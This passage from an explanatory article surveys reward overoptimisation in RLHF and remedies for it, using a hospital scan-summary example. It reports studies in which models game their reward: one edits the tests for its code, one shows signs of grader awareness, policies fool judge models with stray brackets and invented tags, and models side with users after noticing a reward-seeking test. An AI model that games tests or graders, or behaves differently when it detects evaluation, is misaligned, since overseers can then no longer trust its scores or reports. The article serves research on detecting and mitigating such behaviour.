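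The researchers tested the method on models deliberately trained to please one party, and it mostly identified the right one. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat by editing the tests for its code. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating model had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

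The evidence that training increases reward-seeking comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the model in unintended ways. The results don't show that the model pursues reward for its own sake, because a model with some other aim might also try to score well with its grader. But related signs have appeared in other models. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

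Reward-seeking also makes overoptimisation harder to measure. If a model recognises the researchers' reference standard as another grader, it can try to satisfy that standard too. Højmark and colleagues found cases where a model noticed that it was being tested for reward-seeking and sided with users because it expected the test to reward doing so.

### Choosing a reference standard

Every claim that a policy has gone too far depends on the measure that began to fall. The candidates detect different things:

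| Reference standard | What a fall shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A larger reward model | The outputs match the larger model's preferences less well | Errors that both reward models learned from the same labels or share as a family |
| A panel of judge models | Several models from different companies think less of the outputs | Habits that the models share, and faults in their instructions |
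| Fresh human ratings | People like the outputs less | Mistakes that people don't notice |
| Later outcomes | Fewer people got the result that was measured | Anything nobody measured |

A larger reward model is easy to query and gives consistent answers, which is why Gao and colleagues could plot whole curves. It is useful for measuring how fast a proxy degrades or whether more data helps, but much less useful for judging whether the outputs are good, as the repeated opening line in the short stories shows.

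Using judges from different model families reduces the risk that the reference standard shares the proxy's biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses one stronger judge from another family and calls its score "our best available estimate of true quality". It is safer to call such a standard only a stronger reference, as Mahmoud and colleagues do with their panel.

Fresh human ratings are independent of the models' errors, but not of the errors people make. If a policy learns to persuade its raters, as Wen and colleagues' models did, it may persuade new raters too, and the researchers would then see no sign of overoptimisation.

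None of these experiments used later outcomes as the standard. The hospital could, by comparing attendance at the second scan after summaries from each stage of training. This would catch a summary that every doctor liked but that led patients to stay at home, although a new appointment system might affect attendance more than the summaries did. If the hospital used attendance to choose between policies, it would also become a target.

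Some standards for doses are closer to the truth than others, but there may be no truth about what to emphasise. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in its post on the Reddit summaries, where it describes human feedback as a way to train for a desired behaviour, not to decide what that behaviour should be.

Suppose that during training, patients' ratings of the summaries peak at step 200, doctors' ratings at step 400, and attendance at step 600. At step 500, the policy is overoptimised as measured by either set of ratings, but not as measured by attendance. These results don't conflict, because each is about a different measure. There is no further question of whether the policy is really overoptimised unless something makes one of the measures authoritative.

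The four accounts of what makes a specification correct lead to different choices. Someone who judges by patients' actual preferences would stop at step 200, but someone who cares about informed preferences would first want to know how patients would rate the summaries after seeing the attendance figures.

People can recognise some failures even without an agreed standard. Nobody who reads the garbled gymnastics summary thinks it is an improvement, whether they care most about accuracy, style or brevity. By step 700, all three of the hospital's measures are falling, so the hospital can stop training without deciding which one matters most. But between steps 200 and 600, further training leads to more second scans while lowering patients' approval and, later, doctors' approval too.

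## Training against a specification known to be imperfect

The hospital could stop training at step 200 and give up the extra scans. Stopping early is one of several ways to train on a score known to be flawed. Engineers can also make training more cautious where the score is doubtful, treat the score as evidence of what its author wanted, correct it as faults appear, or help the human judges.

### Optimising less

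The KL penalty keeps a policy close to its starting model, on the assumption that this model already behaves tolerably and that the score is most accurate for the kind of output the model writes.

Suppose the hospital's starting model mentions the spot on the lung in 10 per cent of its summaries, and the score gives these one point more than summaries that omit it. One summary in 10,000 contains a string of medical jargon that the score wrongly rates three points above an omission. Under a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each summary's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

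| Penalty β | Mentions the spot | Omits it | Jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 90% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 23% | 77% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 4% | 72% |

A strong penalty keeps the jargon rare but leaves most of the omissions, and weakening it enough to remove them makes the jargon pervasive. The best setting is somewhere in between, and the hospital needs a measure other than the score to find it.

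The protection also depends on how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and both are light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare, relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. If the error is heavy-tailed, so that extreme values are more common, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and performing no better than it.

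This is possible because a rare response can become much more likely with little increase in KL divergence, as long as it stays rare. If the starting model writes a response with probability q and the new policy writes it with a larger but still small probability α, the KL divergence is roughly α ln(α/q). Raising the probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand gives a divergence of about 0.014. If the score wrongly gives this response a million points, the average score rises by 1,000, although the other 999 responses in 1,000 are no better than before.

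The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to be light-tailed. When they searched for strings that one of the models would overrate, the best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That string was so improbable that writing it 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence, while raising the average score by only about 0.02. Capping the score also rules out the heavy-tailed failure. But errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, so the reassuring theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

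Experiments with the penalty have had mixed results. It gave Gao and colleagues no measurable improvement on their gold score, but it helped a great deal in a study by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained small models on school mathematics problems, with the reward coming from either a rule or a small judge model that could see the correct answer. These are the shares of test problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved:

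| | Trained on the rule | Trained on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge, and its performance at mathematics collapsed. In a similar run with a smaller model, the tricks included stray brackets and invented HTML tags. When the reward came from the rule instead, there was less cheating for the penalty to prevent, and the penalty could slow learning. Under that reward, the smaller model solved 44.2 per cent of problems with the penalty and 52.1 per cent without it. Several developers have stopped using the penalty when they train with rule-based rewards.

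Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which penalises how sharply the score changes instead of how far the model has moved from its starting point. A trick with brackets works only if the brackets are exactly right, so slightly altering it changes the score sharply, while a good answer stays good after small changes. The method would not catch a broad error, such as a reward model that gives reassurance a high score in any wording.

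Early stopping needs a sign that training has begun to exploit flaws in the score, such as the self-internalization gap for rubrics. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping training when a detector found signs of reward hacking produced a better chatbot, as judged by GPT-4, than using a KL penalty.

With best-of-n sampling, engineers can limit the number of responses sampled instead. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) attributes the harm from sampling more responses to the reward model's errors on rare, high-scoring responses, which increasingly determine which response is selected. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that, under mild conditions and with a well-chosen number of responses, best-of-n does as well as any method when judged by how often its responses win comparisons.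 It is still vulnerable to reward hacking, and they propose a variant that they prove avoids this problem.

None of this makes the score more accurate, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out. If a model usually omits the spot, a policy that stays close to that model will still omit it fairly often.

### Allowing for uncertainty

A single reward model gives no warning when it is guessing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trains several and compares their scores. Suppose three reward models give a jargon-filled summary 6, 1 and 0, and an honest one 2, 2 and 1.5. The jargon wins on the average, by 2.3 to 1.8, because one badly fooled model is enough to pull the average up. If training uses the lowest score instead, the honest summary wins by 1.5 to 0. A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

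$$r = \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k) - \lambda\,\text{variance}(r_1, \dots, r_k)$$

With λ = 0.1, the jargon scores 1.6 and the honest summary still scores 1.8.

Taking the lowest score works as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. But models trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes. If the doctors favoured reassurance, all three models will give reassuring answers high scores, and the variance will be close to zero. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites 2023 research which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

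*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also discounts rewards when annotators disagree. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks. The annotators were synthetic, and the method assumes that the reward is most wrong where uncertainty is highest. That assumption is reasonable if annotators disagree because a case is hard to judge, but if they disagree about values, discounting pushes the policy towards outputs that nobody disputes. For the hospital, that may mean a bland summary that no patient finds useful.

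A more cautious approach is to list all the objectives the designer might plausibly have and prepare for the worst of them. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has a correlation of ρ with the proxy on the behaviour of some reference policy, such as the model before training. They prove that a new policy π improves on the reference policy by at least

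$$\rho\, m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

standard deviations of the true reward. Here m is the gain in the average proxy score, also in standard deviations, and χ² measures how differently the two policies behave. It is large when the new policy often does things that the old one rarely did.

For a policy with m = 1 and χ² = 2, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With a correlation of 0.6, the guarantee falls to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the policy might be worse than the one it replaced. Training searches for the policy with the best guarantee. In five simulated environments, this gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that relied on one proxy and penalised distance from the reference policy.

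Engineers can't observe the true reward, so they have to guess how well the proxy correlates with it. The guarantee also covers only policies that do only things the reference policy already does. For any other behavior, the proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount, so there is no assurance in advance that a really new strategy is good.

### The stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design gives a reason to be more uncertain about some things than others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular situations in mind. They assume that a designer is likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour the designer would truly like in those situations:

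$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \cdot \text{true reward, under } w^*, \text{ of the behaviour that } \tilde w \text{ produces in training}\big)$$

Here w̃ is the written reward, w* is the intended one, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer w* from w̃.

Suppose Alice is programming a robot to reach a target, and expects it to encounter dirt and grass. She writes a reward of −1 for each square of dirt and −3 for each square of grass, and the code gives 0 for anything else. On her training map, the robot can cross either six squares of dirt or four of grass, and under this reward it crosses the dirt.

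The robot starts out thinking that Alice's true penalty for grass is equally likely to be 3 or 1 a square. If it is 3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12, so the dirt is clearly better. If it is 1, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −4, so Alice has made a mistake. Suppose that β = 1 and that Alice had two rewards to choose from, one for each route. She would have picked the one for the dirt with a probability of 99.8 per cent in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. Because she did pick it, the robot's confidence that the penalty is 3 rises from 50 to 89 per cent.

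Now the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered. It entertains three possibilities, that a square of lava is worth −100, 0 or +100 to her. Her map had no lava, so her reward would have produced the same behaviour there in all three cases. It therefore says nothing about lava, and each possibility keeps its starting probability of one third. The robot can take ten squares of dirt, or a short cut with four squares of dirt and two of lava:

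| True value of a lava square | Probability | Dirt route | Lava route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 1/3 | −10 | −204 |
| 0 | 1/3 | −10 | −4 |
| +100 | 1/3 | −10 | +196 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally values the short cut at −4 and drives into the lava. So does a robot that averages over the three possibilities, because the average is also −4. The robot avoids the lava only if it considers the three possibilities and also plans cautiously, for instance by comparing the worst case for each route, which is −204 for the short cut and −10 for the longer route.

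Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran simulations of this kind, with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava in the test. Robots that combined the inference with worst-case planning entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds did worse when they first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because they could mistake lava for the target.

The cautious robot would also avoid a pot of gold if Alice had not thought of one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will be a better use of the robot's uncertainty. If the hospital's rubric was written before any report contained a genetic test, the omission of genetic results would not be evidence that they are unimportant, and the model could ask a doctor about them.

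The method helps less when the designer considered something and got it wrong. If Alice had tested the robot on grass and misjudged the damage, the method would treat her mistake as good evidence. It also works only if one of its candidate rewards is close to the true one.

### Assistance games

An assistance game extends this inference to everything a person does while the system is working. The person and the assistant act in the same environment and share a reward that depends on a goal θ, which only the person knows at the start. They jointly maximise

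$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where a^H and a^R are the actions of the person and the assistant. The assistant has to infer θ from what the person does. Its reward depends on the goal and not on the person's approval, so in theory it gains nothing by persuading the person that a bad result is good. It does gain by asking a question when the answer would change what it does.

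Researchers had solved such games only in settings with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from one of more than 10^400 possible plans and the assistant cannot see which. Their assistant predicts the plan and the person's next moves, then searches ahead for useful actions. With a simulated person, it built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only 3 per cent.

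Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others.

An assistant of this kind needs an accurate model of people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what an action reveals about someone's goal depends on how that person would have acted under every other goal. The model therefore has to include the normative assumptions that behaviour alone cannot supply.

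In Minecraft, the simulation had the plan during training, so it could count the correct blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for chatbots, written task descriptions could serve as hidden goals, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then get no reward for deceiving the simulated user, but it would still be rewarded for deceiving the judge.

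Spizzirri objects that being unsure which goal a person has is different from being unsure whether the person has a single consistent goal. Someone who wants to know everything about the spot but also wants to be left in peace may have no θ for the assistant to find. An assistant that keeps asking would still be useful to that person, although it might get a different answer each time.

### Renewing the specification

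A designer who cannot foresee how a policy will exploit a reward can wait and see. Christiano and colleagues already collected new comparisons as their agents improved. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written reward and learn only a correction:

$$\hat r(s, a, s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

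where s′ is the situation that follows action a. The correction g starts at zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, sets its behaviour beside that of a reference policy, and asks which is better. It then adjusts g to fit the answers and trains again.

One of their test tasks was to control a fleet of self-driving cars to keep traffic flowing well. The written reward was average speed, and the cars learned to block a motorway slip road, which kept slower traffic from joining. Suppose blocking scores 10, letting cars in scores 7, and a rater prefers letting cars in. The correction could fix the order by raising the 7 or lowering the 10. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a penalty that favours lowering the 10, because the reference policy may be mediocre and its behaviour should not be given a bonus. Another penalty keeps the correction near zero where the written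 reward already agrees with the rater. Both penalties fade over time, in case the written reward is wrong in some other way.

They tested the method on traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses for diabetes and a small gardening game. It matched or beat every alternative in all four, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. After two rounds of correction, it was well ahead in all of them except traffic, where it tied with one alternative. It worked even when the reference policy acted at random.

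These experiments used simulated raters whose preferences came from the true reward with some noise. These raters could therefore recognise a bad lockdown policy more reliably than real people. Even so, training for longer on the repaired insulin reward eventually made the treatment worse, so the repair had not removed every fault.

For language models, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to look for faults in the reward model. Every five training steps, this model reads 32 of the policy's responses with their scores and may write one new penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge model then checks every response for the listed habits and subtracts half a point for each one it finds. The method drops a penalty once the habit disappears.

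When trained with the reward model alone, a counselling model came to start about 60 per cent of its replies with "Okay", and a fiction model used the word "galactic" in almost every story. Training with the penalties gave better final scores on outside benchmarks, 3.80 against 3.37 for counselling and 60.5 against 54.8 for fiction. The same model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. But the difference was slightly larger with a different grader, Kimi K3, at 4.06 against 3.54.

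Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the counselling reward model itself. They retrained it on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 new ones that targeted the habits they had found. Its accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, and a new policy exploited it in mostly new ways. One round of repair is therefore not enough, and correction has to continue as long as training does.

Renewal works only for faults that somebody can recognise once they occur. A reader will notice the galaxies in a set of 32 stories but, without the medical reports, won't notice what 32 patient summaries leave out.

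### Helping the judge

A critic model, trained to write critiques, could help raters catch omissions by letting them find out more in the time available. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which such critics found more bugs in code than unaided people did. When the bugs were mistakes that models had made naturally, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. The critics also found errors in training data that earlier raters had called flawless. But they invented bugs too, though a person and a critic working together invented fewer than the critic alone.

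Critiques can help train a model stronger than the critic, as in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026). The stronger model revises its answer after reading each critique, and training keeps the critique only if it was relevant and the revision is correct. This filter requires known answers, so it can't be used for tasks without them, where critics would help most.

A rater who hears from only one adviser may simply believe it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, even when those advisers argued for the wrong answer, and so became less accurate. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and each can point out the other's errors. If one debater claims that the hospital's summary is complete, the other can direct the doctor to page 31, so the doctor reads one page instead of forty. Debate assumes that exposing a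 false claim is easier than defending it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with people judging claims about COVID-19. Among those with sceptical views, accuracy rose from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent after a debate and from 59.3 to 64.3 per cent after advice from a single model. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Among people with mainstream views, those who stayed wrong became more confident in 20.0 per cent of cases after advice from a single model and in 9.9 per cent after a debate.

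Results from 2026 suggest that the benefit of debate depends on the judge and the task. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the finding stated in its title, while *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weaker model judges in domains with checkable answers. The second paper notes that earlier gains were clearest when the debaters could quote a text the judge had not seen, and smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. The hospital's summaries resemble the tasks with a quotable text, since the missing evidence is a sentence in a report.

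Debate can fail when a dishonest argument is so long and complicated that neither the judge nor the opponent can find the error. A newer form, prover-estimator debate, is designed to reduce this risk.

Splitting a task into parts gives the judge smaller questions. The hospital could give forty people one page of the report each, ask whether it recommends any follow-up, and check the summary against their answers. But small errors add up. If each person is right 99 per cent of the time, independently, the chance that all forty are right is only 67 per cent. Some facts also depend on more than one page. For example, a drug on page 5 may be dangerous because of a kidney result on page 22.

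*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes formal versions of debate that treat a task as a long computation that includes questions for a person. They guarantee that the person needs to answer only a few of these questions to catch a false claim. But the proofs define correctness by the person's answers, so they don't protect against wrong answers.

### Hidden facts and differing values

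These responses do different things for a costly-to-check task, such as finding the omitted scan, and a judgement-dependent one, such as choosing what the summary should emphasise:

| Response | Costly-to-check task | Judgement-dependent task |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise less | Limits the harm from errors nobody has found, but preserves the starting model's omissions | Preserves the starting model's emphasis, which nobody may have chosen |
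| Allow for uncertainty | Helps if the reward models or raters disagree about the fact | Favours whatever draws the fewest objections |
| Treat the reward as evidence | Identifies cases the designer did not consider, so that someone can check them | Can learn what one patient wants, but not how to weigh one patient against another |
| Renew the specification | Corrects faults that raters recognise when they see them | Follows the views of whoever gives the new feedback |
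| Help the judge | Can bring the missing evidence to the rater | Tells raters about consequences and leaves the weighing to them |

Only better judging directly adds information about a hidden fact. If critics and debaters keep pointing doctors to the right page, the doctors' verdicts should move closer to the ones they would reach with unlimited time. The hospital can test this by having a few doctors read some reports in full.

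The question of emphasis may have no such verdict. The doctors split three to two over the reassuring summary. If they hear a debate that brings up the attendance records, those who chose reassurance to raise attendance will probably change their votes. A doctor who chose it to spare patients a year of worry may not, and another debate about attendance is unlikely to change that doctor's mind.
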